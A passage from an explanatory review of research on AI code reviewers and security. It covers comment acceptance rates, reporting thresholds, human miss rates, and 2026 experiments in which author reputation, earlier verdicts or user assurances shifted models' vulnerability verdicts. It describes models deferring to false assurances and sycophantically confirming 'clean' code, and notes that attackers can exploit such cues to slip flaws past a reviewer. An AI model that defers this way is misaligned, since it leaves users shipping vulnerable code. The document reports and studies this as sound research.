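*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied add-ons that send each pull request to a language model and post the reply. Of the 16 most popular in January 2025, four had enough data to compare. Developers changed the code in response to 60% of human comments and, depending on the tool, 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on a particular block of lines prompted changes more often than tools that commented on a whole file. With the most popular tool, 40% of comments contained no specific suggestion. Most of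 the add-ons ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation or older, so the figures are out of date for current products.

Other studies report much higher numbers. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) gathered 54,791 comments by Copilot, Cursor, Codex and two other agents in 342 Python projects. Of the comments they could label, they classed 71% as useful. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved about 74% of an AI reviewer's comments and marked the other 26.2% "Won't Fix" or "Closed". *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes an AI reviewer built specifically for security, and its developers report that engineers accept more than 70% of its reviews in production.

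These studies measured different things:

| Study | What counted as success | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later code change dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Developers merged the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone closed the thread as resolved, or wrote that they had fixed the problem | 71% | Not measured |
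| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers marked the comment as resolved | 74% | Not measured |
| *iCodeReviewer* | Engineers accepted the review | Over 70% | Not measured |

A developer can close a thread on GitHub without changing the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing the fault, and notes that most published rates count only applied edits or closed threads. The 71% is best read as an upper limit on how often developers fixed something.

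The comments that developers left open are also hard to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues counted 15,652 of them, and only 1,056 had received a reply. In a sample of those discussions, the most common reasons for leaving a comment open were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Nobody knows whether developers rejected the 93% without replies or never read them. If one of them described a real vulnerability, the AI reviewer caught it, but the code shipped with it anyway.

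### Security comments and later vulnerabilities

None of the large studies reports what share of AI comments concerns security. Zhong and colleagues sorted comments into nine types, and Cynthia and colleagues used fifteen, but neither scheme has a security category. In the fifteen-type scheme, an SQL injection would probably fall under "validation" and a race condition under "timing", alongside many bugs that no attacker could exploit.

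The nearest available figure for how often reviewers comment on security is for code review in general. *SeRe* (2026), which describes a dataset of review comments, reports that 151 of 3,727 comments, or about 4%, were related to security. Of those, 39% concerned memory management and 24% concerned concurrency. If AI reviewers commented on security at the same rate, the comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected would include roughly 2,200 about security. That would be enough for a proper study of how developers respond to security warnings, but the rate for AI reviewers could easily be higher or lower.

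There is even less evidence on vulnerabilities discovered later in changes that an AI had reviewed. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues follow a comment past the merge. To measure misses, a researcher would have to wait for someone to discover a vulnerability, trace it back to the change that introduced it, and look up what the AI reviewer wrote. The tracing is error-prone. AI review on this scale is also recent, and a vulnerability can remain in merged code for years, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a count made now would include only the vulnerabilities that were found quickly.

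### How products choose a reporting threshold

If developers reject five out of six suggestions, a vendor has good reason to post fewer. It can ask the model for fewer findings or discard some afterwards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers both have settings for this, described in the first section, and GitHub's announcements show whether it prefers to post more or fewer security findings.

GitHub's command-line tool has a security review command that returns "high-confidence security findings", each scored by severity and confidence. It scans for 11 categories of high-impact vulnerability. GitHub says the scan in the Copilot app is tuned to common, high-impact classes and returns a prioritised list of results. So GitHub filters findings by at least the model's confidence and the type of flaw. It doesn't publish the confidence level below which it drops a finding, or the share of real vulnerabilities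 that fall below that level.

The categories GitHub lists in its announcement are mostly web application flaws, such as injection, cross-site scripting, hard-coded credentials and weak cryptography. Out-of-bounds writes and race conditions are not on the list, although memory and concurrency account for most of the security comments in *SeRe*. The list may be incomplete, and the command may well report a buffer overflow when it finds one, but a team that writes C would still be unwise to treat an empty report as proof that its code is secure.

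The usual measure of success, the share of comments that developers act on, can also improve when the reviewer comments less. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments and developers act on 50, including 8 about real vulnerabilities. The vendor then raises the threshold for posting, so the reviewer posts 40 comments and developers act on 30, including 5 about vulnerabilities. The share has risen from 50% to 75%, and the product feels much better to use, but it misses three more vulnerabilities, which won't appear on a dashboard of accepted comments.

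Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 sol with and without the Codex Security add-on at the same reasoning effort. With the add-on, the model identified 126 vulnerabilities, down from 148, and returned 72 empty reports, up from 41, while the estimated cost per review rose about fivefold. The prompts and workflows also differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. It does show that a product sold for security can return empty reports more often than the model alone.

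Developers also apply their own thresholds. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 74% of the vulnerabilities somewhere in its reports, but its first finding was the right one in only 47% to 55% of the changes (a range because the position of some findings was unclear). A developer in a hurry who reads only the first comment would miss at least a quarter of the vulnerabilities the model had found.

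### Silence that looks like deference

An AI reviewer may stay silent about a vulnerability because of the product's reporting threshold rather than deference to the author. Suppose a pull request contains an SQL injection, and its description includes the sentence "all input is validated upstream". The reviewer posts nothing, the team merges the change, and someone later exploits the flaw. The reviewer could have trusted the description. But if the model was 70% sure of the flaw and the product only posts findings above 80%, the reviewer would have stayed silent regardless of the description.

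The two causes can also work together. Suppose the model would have been 85% sure of the flaw without the description, and the reassuring sentence lowers this to 75%. With a reporting threshold of 80%, the sentence stops the reviewer from reporting the flaw. With a threshold of 50%, the reviewer reports it either way, so an outside observer would see no deference even though the sentence lowered the model's confidence by the same amount.

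A strict threshold can therefore turn a small amount of deference into a miss, so an experiment on a bare model may not predict how the same model behaves inside a product. A vendor could reduce these misses by loosening the threshold, without retraining the model, but this would produce more false alarms.

Public pull requests don't show whether an AI reviewer failed to notice a vulnerability or noticed it and didn't report it, because GitHub shows only the comments the reviewer posted. The possible vulnerabilities it considered and dropped stay in the vendor's logs. The field studies above therefore can't be used to estimate how many misses come from deference.

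### Searches of whole code bases

Some of the best-known results for AI and security come from searching existing code for vulnerabilities, which is a different activity from code review. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla's engineers and many outside researchers had examined that code for years, so this is strong evidence that the model can find serious flaws. The miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Firefox contained, and 22 would be most of them if there were 30 but about 1% if there were 2,000.

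A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate the total number of vulnerabilities. Suppose a second, independent search finds 20 vulnerabilities, 11 of which were among the first 22. The second search has then found half of the first 22. If it also found about half of all the vulnerabilities, the total is about 40.

The method assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find and that the two searches fail independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI models. In the test by Yang and colleagues, every model missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than independent errors would produce. Flaws that are hard for one model to find tend to be hard for others, so both searches miss them and the estimate is too low.

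Searching a code base is also a different task for the model from routine review. The people running a search can choose promising files, run the model over them repeatedly, and discard failed attempts, and any flaw they find counts as a success. A routine reviewer has to check whatever change arrives, usually once and within minutes, and must find the particular flaw in that change if there is one.

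Yang and colleagues recount that the agent in Google's Big Sleep project started from a recent change to the SQLite database and found a vulnerability only loosely related to that change. The search was successful, but it would be hard to score as a review of the change.

More effort does help with individual changes, up to a point. Yang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 inside Defending Code, Anthropic's program for running its models on security work. A direct review by Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost about 44 cents on average. Defending Code cost about ten times as much and raised the detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it completed. It found all ten concurrency flaws, while no model working directly had found more than six. It also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings. Sorting through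 that many findings for one real vulnerability is practical for a team running a dedicated search, but a developer waiting to merge a small change generally won't do it.

### What human reviewers miss

Miss rates for AI reviewers are easier to interpret alongside those for human reviewers. The most detailed evidence on human reviewers predates the use of language models. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source operating system behind Google's Chromebooks, where colleagues review every change.

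Paul and colleagues used a case-control design to compare reviews that had caught a security defect with reviews that had let one through. Medical researchers use this design to study rare diseases. They compare the histories of people who have the disease with those of people who don't, rather than following everyone and waiting to see who falls ill.

For the first group, the researchers searched the comments of 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words and found 7,572 matching comments. Two of the researchers checked these and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a real security defect and the code's author had accepted it. For the second group, they traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews that had approved vulnerable code.

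The study's design doesn't support a 42% miss rate for human reviewers (374 of 890), because the two groups come from separate searches and their relative size depends on how thorough each search was. A longer list of keywords would have lowered the apparent miss rate, and a more active bug tracker would have raised it. Neither group includes vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

Comparisons between kinds of flaw are more informative:

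| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
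| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to know. A call to an unsafe C function is visible on a single line, but a reviewer may have to follow memory through several files to notice that a program uses it after releasing it. This explanation is plausible, but the sampling may exaggerate the contrast. Automated testing tools are good at exposing the use of released memory, so more of those misses end up in a bug tracker. A dangerous function that never causes a visible failure may stay in the code unreported.

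CodeRabbit had the same difficulty in tests, doing far better on flaws visible in the code than on missing protections. People and AI reviewers also both struggle with changes spread across many files or directories. In Chromium OS, the number of directories a change touched was the best single predictor of a miss. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse on changes to more than five files, though for one model the difference could have been due to chance. If people and AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, using both will help less than their separate scores suggest.

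In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, less time for each review, or a lack of security skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The odds of catching a vulnerability were 4.55 times as high when a change was marked as a bug fix, possibly because the label makes reviewers more alert. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

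Paul and colleagues included the code author's experience in their analysis because human reviewers might defer to a seasoned colleague and look less carefully. They found no significant effect, but they measured experience by the number of changes an author had previously submitted, which is only a rough proxy for reputation. Reviewers also did slightly better when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes reviewers careless, at least in this project.

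### People and AI reviewers compared directly

A fair comparison would give people and AI reviewers the same vulnerable and safe changes under similar conditions. The benchmarks can't provide this comparison because the sample used by Yang and colleagues contains only flaws that human reviewers missed, and the one used by Yu and colleagues contains only flaws that they caught. Results on the Yang sample do show that current models could catch many flaws that got past the existing review process.

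*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a review written by a language model. They found more low-severity problems than developers without one, but not more high-severity problems. They also didn't save time or feel more confident in their conclusions, and the AI review redirected their attention. The benefit of such a review presumably depends on the quality of the model, so repeating the study with models from late 2026 could give different results.

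Human and AI reviewers also write different kinds of comments. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI comments either reported a defect or proposed an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such a question can expose a missing security check even if the reviewer hasn't noticed the flaw. Standard benchmarks would give no credit for the question because they require a correct description of the vulnerability.

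### Whether people check less after an AI review

Developers may treat the absence of AI comments as approval. In the survey reported in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, one developer said reviewers may overlook other problems because they assume the bot would have mentioned them. This is one person's prediction about colleagues and doesn't measure whether they miss problems for this reason.

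The controlled study suggests one way AI review could cause people to miss vulnerabilities. If AI comments draw people towards certain lines, they may spend less time on the rest, including lines with a vulnerability that the AI missed. But the study reported only that people found no more high-severity problems than before, not that they found fewer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the best evidence of declining scrutiny, although it concerns code that AI agents wrote rather than reviewed. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests. As these reviewers gained experience with such pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The median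 pull request had not become smaller either.

The paper attributes the change to habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, which agent-written changes needed little attention. The approval figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether more faults got through. Reviewers also took 3.5 times as long to respond, which fits an overloaded queue but is compatible with either explanation.

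How people treat AI-written code may not show how they treat code an AI has approved, because someone relying on an AI review is trusting a second check rather than the code's author, and may feel that the job is already done. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of developers the same vulnerable change and telling only one group that an AI reviewer had found no problems. If that group caught fewer vulnerabilities, AI misses would do more harm than the AI's miss rate suggests, because they would also make developers less likely to catch what the AI missed.

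## Experiments on author reputation and the wording of the request

In 2026, two teams published tests in which models reviewed the same vulnerable and patched code several times, with only the surrounding text changed. Both found that this text can change a model's verdict on a large share of samples. Mostly, it made a model more or less likely to flag any code, vulnerable or patched. It had much less effect on the model's ability to tell the two apart, which was already poor.

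### Twelve introductions to the same code

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models one function at a time and asked whether it was safe or vulnerable. The C and C++ functions were the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set. The 1,242 Java functions and 970 Python functions came from CleanVul and were all vulnerable, so only the C and C++ results include a false positive rate.

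Each prompt introduced the code in one of twelve ways, six reassuring and six alarming:

| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's background | The team's principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | A junior developer, newly hired and fresh from university |
| Author's track record | A long-time contributor whose thousands of patches make the software faster | A newcomer whose only earlier contribution the project rejected as inefficient |
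| Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a damaging breach |
| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | The analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier checks | The code passed its pre-merge security checks | It did not pass them |

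Project Zero is Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Shahriar and colleagues also ran a neutral prompt that only asked for a verdict.

The next table shows the change in each model's detection rate on the C and C++ functions, in percentage points, when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one. A negative number means the model flagged fewer vulnerable functions with the alarming version. Differences of one point or less are not statistically significant, and all the others are.

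| Model | Author's background | Author's track record | Consequences | Task | Earlier verdict | Earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 1 | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0 |
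| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

### Naming the author

The first five models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Four of them flagged fewer vulnerable functions when the prompt credited the security engineer than in the neutral test. The drop ranged from 7.4 percentage points for Llama 4 to 17.5 for Mistral Small 3, which went from flagging 82% of the functions to 64%. When the prompt named the junior developer instead, the same four models flagged 3 to 6 points more than in the neutral test. Most of the difference between the two prompts therefore came from crediting the security engineer.

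The three commercial models responded much less to the author's standing. GPT 5.2 flagged slightly more vulnerable functions in all three languages when the prompt credited the security engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged more, by 10 points in Java and 6 points in Python. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals.

On C and C++, mentioning an author made Claude more likely to flag code as vulnerable, but the author's rank made almost no difference. Claude flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions in the neutral test, 83% when the prompt credited the engineer, and 82% when it credited the junior developer. Its false positive rate rose even more, from 63% in the neutral test to 80% with the engineer and 78% with the junior developer.

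Shahriar and colleagues interpret the small gap between the results for the two code authors as opposite effects cancelling out. Claude called 12 vulnerable functions safe only when the engineer was the author, and 15 only when the junior developer was. But ordinary variation between runs would also produce similar numbers in both directions. When the researchers repeated the test three times on a smaller set, they found no clear effect of the code author's rank on Claude.

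The largest author effect in the study may not be due to reputation alone. Llama 3.3 flagged 39% of vulnerable functions from the long-time contributor and 85% from the newcomer. Shahriar and colleagues intended both descriptions to be unrelated to security, but the newcomer's mentions memory bottlenecks, and many vulnerabilities in C and C++ are memory-handling errors. The phrase may have served as a hint about the code.

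Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, had models judge whether programs were correct, and found that claims of authority led them to accept wrong code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several cues, including ones about authority and the code's origin. Several pushed models towards the answer the prompt favoured, which raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong. By contrast, in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research manuscripts, and the author's prestige changed neither their scores nor how often they found errors.

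Paul and colleagues found that an author's experience made no significant difference to human reviewers. That finding isn't directly comparable with Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, because theirs showed the reviewer the author's credentials.

### Describing the task

The wording of the request affected all eight models in the same direction. The reminder that false alarms cause delays had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate on C and C++ by an average of 25 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 52% to 11%, and GPT 5.2's from 90% to 69%. The warning about a security breach left the average almost unchanged, presumably because a request to look for vulnerabilities already implies that missing one is bad.

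Asking a model to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered its detection rate by only 3.5 points on average, while asking it to identify violations raised the rate by 16 points. With the second wording, Qwen3 Coder's detection rate nearly doubled, from 39% to 76%, but its false positive rate also rose from 38% to 75%, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't show that the prompt was better.

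These results are weaker evidence of deference than the results on author reputation. A sentence about delays makes no claim about the code. It implies that false alarms are a problem, and a careful human reviewer might respond by reporting only the issues they were sure of. In that case, the instructions have raised the model's reporting threshold, and the model isn't deferring to anyone's judgment of the code. In practice, a team could suppress security findings by accident if someone added a line about keeping the merge queue moving to a reviewer's custom instructions, thinking only of comments on style.

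### Reporting an earlier verdict

The author's rank had little effect on how many vulnerable functions Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged, but an earlier verdict had a large effect. The model flagged 61% of them when told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and 89% when told that the analysis had marked it vulnerable. A vaguer statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks lowered the rate by only 2.3 points compared with the neutral prompt.

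Other models showed a similar difference between explicit and vague reassurance. In five of the six models that followed the earlier verdict, explicit reassurance changed detection by an average of 11 points from the neutral level, while vague reassurance changed it by 4. Alarming statements changed it by 8 points, whether explicit or vague.

Two models, GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3, went against the explicit verdict. GPT 5.2 flagged 9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions when told that the analysis had marked them vulnerable, and being told that they were safe made no difference. Mistral Small 3 did follow the vague verdict. A team therefore can't assume that a cue that makes one model more cautious will do the same for another model, or even for the same model if the cue is reworded.

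These cues gave only an outcome, with no reasons, unlike the fabricated tool notes covered under the experiments on false assurances, which also describe supposed checks in the code. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect in a judging task unrelated to vulnerabilities. Accuracy on one group of samples fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included metadata with a wrong earlier label. Other parts of the metadata also changed, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

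### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

Cues that made a model flag more vulnerable functions also made it flag more patched ones. Across the 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.99 points of extra false positives. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob, which changes how readily a model answers "vulnerable" without improving its analysis.

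The models' reasons support the same conclusion. GPT 5.2 initially called nine vulnerable functions safe, then flagged them when the prompt credited the security engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. In one of the failures, the code assumed that names in an input file were unique, so a file with duplicate names would crash the program. GPT 5.2 instead reported a dangling pointer that did not exist.

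However, most of these models could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones even with the neutral prompt. Llama 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the patched ones, Qwen3 Coder flagged 39% and 38%, and Mistral Small 3 flagged slightly more patched functions than vulnerable ones. If a model can't tell two groups of code apart, anything that makes it flag more of one group will also make it flag more of the other. The matching rates therefore partly reflect how hard the PrimeVul pairs are.

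Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some ability to distinguish the pairs, but the warning about a security breach appears to have removed it. With the neutral prompt, its detection rate was 73% and its false positive rate was 63%. With the warning, both rates were 67%. Calculated from these published rates with the formula in the first section, d' fell from 0.27 to about zero. A difference of that size on 435 pairs could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that a warning meant to make the reviewer more careful can make it less accurate.

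In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) provide a better test of whether prompts mainly change a model's threshold for responding, because their models were good at the task. They measured how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. Average d', which measures how well the models told the two apart, was between 2.2 and 2.5 for every kind of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The prompts changed d' slightly and inconsistently, but shifted the threshold for refusing much more. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusal than when it emphasised answering. Refusing requests is a different task from finding vulnerabilities, and the three strongest models answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. Still, the result makes it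 less likely that the pattern in code review comes only from the models' weakness.

### Which vulnerabilities are easiest to suppress

Shahriar and colleagues found that changing the author moved detection by an average of 9 points for flaws that a reviewer can recognise from a familiar pattern, such as an out-of-bounds write, and 17 points for flaws that require following the program's state, such as division by zero. They suggest that models are less certain about flaws that need reasoning, so a small cue is enough to change the verdict.

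Much of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that fewer of the familiar patterns were near the reporting threshold to begin with. In the four models with a reported neutral detection rate, that rate was 91% for familiar patterns and 79% for flaws that need reasoning. If a cue raised the reporting threshold by half a standard deviation for both kinds, detection would fall by about 11 points for the familiar patterns and 17 points for the others. Under either explanation, a reassuring sentence is more likely to make models miss the flaws they already find harder to detect.

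### Five statements about 497 files

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran a similar test on whole files. They used 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects, with a median length of 707 lines. The flaws were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, and reading or writing outside a buffer. Six models reviewed every file five times, with prompts that differed only in what they said about the code:

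- nothing (the neutral prompt)
- that it might contain vulnerabilities
- that it contained a named type of vulnerability
- that it seemed secure
- that it was free of the named type

Telling the models that a vulnerability was present made little difference to most of them, because they already flagged nearly every file. With the neutral prompt, five of the six flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable files and 88% of the patched ones. Suggesting that the code seemed secure changed the flagging rates of four models by less than two points, but lowered those of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small and inexpensive models, by 23 and 54 points respectively.

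Firmly stating that the code was free of the vulnerability had a much larger effect. Each cell in the table gives the result with the neutral prompt, then the result with that statement. The values of d' and c are calculated here from the published rates.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.26 | −1.9 → +1.9 |
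| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.5 → +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.8 → −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.6 → −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.4 → −0.9 |

GPT-4o-mini is the most extreme example. With the neutral prompt, z(0.972) is 1.911 and z(0.968) is 1.852. Their difference gives a d' of about 0.06, so the model was practically guessing. Their average with the sign reversed gives a c of about −1.9, which means the model flagged almost everything. After the false assurance, the two values are −1.799 and −2.054, so d' is about 0.26 and c is about +1.9. The model was still close to guessing, but it now flagged almost nothing.

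Even before the one-sentence change, GPT-4o-mini was little use for distinguishing vulnerable files from patched ones. It flagged 97% of the vulnerable files, but also 242 of the 250 patched files. Its drop in detection rate therefore exaggerates how much the change harmed its reviews.

The small rise in d' for most models doesn't mean that the false assurance made them better reviewers. GPT-4o-mini flagged only nine vulnerable files and five patched ones after the assurance, so a difference of two or three files would change its d' considerably. The formula for d' also assumes equally wide bell curves, an assumption that failed for every model tested in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), on a different task. If it failed to the same degree here, a shift in the threshold as large as GPT-4o-mini's could raise the calculated d' by 0.6 or more with no change in ability.

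### The reasons behind the flags

Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with the projects' fixes. With the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, but only 54% of those detections named the real vulnerability. It therefore correctly identified the flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files (calculated from the two published rates). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.4% of detections named the real vulnerability, equivalent to about 41% of the vulnerable files.

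By the same calculation, the false assurance surprisingly did not reduce the number of real vulnerabilities either model named, even though it removed many flags. Opus 4.5 flagged fewer vulnerable files, but 61.5% of its explanations were now right, so it correctly identified the vulnerability in about 55% of all the vulnerable files. Sonnet 4.5 went from about 41% to 44%. On balance, the flags they dropped must have been mostly wrong.

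The prompt may have accidentally helped the models, because a claim that a file contains no SQL injection also names a vulnerability to look for. Naming the vulnerability type also helped in Neef and colleagues' test. A false assurance that didn't name the type might have caused more misses.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, caught only eight of the 247 vulnerable files, although all but one of its nine remaining detections were correct.

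Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 alarms on patched files and found that a quarter described real bugs unrelated to the vulnerability under study, which the projects later fixed. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If that held for all its alarms on patched files, its true false positive rate with the neutral prompt would be about 37%, not 88%. The estimate comes from only 40 files, but it is enough to show that patched files can still contain real bugs and that the d' values above understate Opus 4.5's ability, because they measure how well it separates files with one known flaw from files without that flaw, rather than files with any flaw from clean ones.

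Most of the alarms that were actually false came from the model misreading the code. In 40% of them, it overlooked an existing check, and in 39% it misstated what the code did. Changing the reporting threshold wouldn't correct either mistake.

### Whether a reviewer should ignore the cues

Some use of context is sensible. If junior developers do write more vulnerabilities, a reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is safe has a reason to be more suspicious of their work. Shahriar and colleagues consider this objection and reject it, arguing that closer inspection of safe code should not produce more false alarms. But that argument applies only to a reviewer who can settle the question by looking closely. A reviewer who remains unsure has to choose a threshold for flagging code, and lowering it for a riskier author will catch more vulnerabilities and raise more false alarms.

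According to signal detection theory, a reviewer that wants to make the fewest errors overall should adjust its threshold for different authors by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their odds of writing vulnerable code, divided by d'. If 2% of a senior engineer's changes are vulnerable and 6% of a junior's are, the odds are about 3.1 times as high for the junior, and the logarithm of 3.1 is about 1.14. A reviewer with a d' of 2 should therefore lower its threshold by 0.57 standard deviations for the junior's code. A reviewer with a d' of 0.5 should lower it by 2.3, because a reviewer that is worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code should rely more on who wrote it.

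This may be part of why the open-weight models, which were mostly the worst at telling the pairs apart, also responded most to the author. None of the prompts said how often each kind of author makes mistakes, so there is no correct answer against which to judge the size of their response. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a test on other kinds of text in which the prompt did state the underlying rate. Some models adjusted their answers too little and others too much, and the size of the adjustment depended on the wording.

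Even a sensible adjustment carries a security risk, because it depends on the information about the author or the earlier check being true, and the person submitting the code often supplies that information. Both vulnerability studies also show that an attacker can exploit these effects to get a flaw past an AI reviewer. The trials of independent review examine one remedy, withholding the description from the reviewer.

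### A user who is sure the code is clean

None of the experiments so far used a user's stated opinion as a cue, so none tested for sycophancy in the narrow sense. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) did test for it in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, but on code smells rather than vulnerabilities. Code smells are signs of poor design, such as an overly long method, that make a program harder to maintain but aren't necessarily faults.

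Two small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion), received 175 samples for each of four code smells. About 18% of the samples had the smell. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to be "100% confident" that the code was clean and asked the model to confirm it. In another, the user said a static analyser had found no problems.

| Smell | Qwen, user is confident | Qwen, analyser found nothing | Llama, user is confident | Llama, analyser found nothing |
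|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (a class that does too much) | 6% | 3% | 37% | 18% |
| Feature envy (a method that mostly uses another class's data) | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Data class (a class that only stores data) | 4% | 2% | 17% | 2% |
| Long method | 16% | 0% | 50% | 4% |

These detection rates are very low, but every misleading prompt stated an opinion and also asked the model to answer "none". A model that complied may have been following the instruction rather than agreeing with the opinion, and the experiment can't separate the two.

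The comparison between columns is more informative because the user asked for the same answer in both prompts. Llama detected far fewer smells when the user cited a clean report from an analyser than when the user was merely confident. If sycophancy towards the user were the only cause, the analyser's report should have made little difference, so the result points to deference in general.

Fahad and colleagues don't report detection rates for their neutral prompt, but some of their other figures allow a rough check. For feature envy, Qwen answered "none" to every sample after the misleading prompts, which differed from its answer to the neutral prompt in 73% of cases. It must therefore have reported the smell in 73% of the samples with the neutral prompt, although only about 18% had it. Like GPT-4o-mini, it greatly over-reported the smell with the neutral prompt and stopped reporting it after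 the misleading ones.

The study's main measure, the "false alignment rate", exceeds 90% in many cases. It seems to include cases where the model correctly agreed that code was clean, since the model could only wrongly agree on the 18% of samples that had a code smell.

They also tried a prompt that required the model to list evidence from the code before giving a verdict. Detection rose to between 35% and 63%, depending on the smell and the model. That prompt also described the user's statement as an unverified claim and no longer asked for the answer "none", so any of the three changes may have contributed to the improvement.

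### From short verdicts to real reviews

These experiments gave the models little chance to work through the code. Shahriar and colleagues told them to return only a verdict with an explanation of at most ten words, and not to explain their thinking. A model that has to trace a value through the code before answering might rely less on the author's job title, or it might find more elaborate reasons to agree with the author. Neither vulnerability study compared short answers with long ones.

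The models also received just one function or file, in a single prompt, so they couldn't check a claim against the rest of the repository. Unlike AI reviewers in daily use, they received no diff and couldn't tell what the author had changed.

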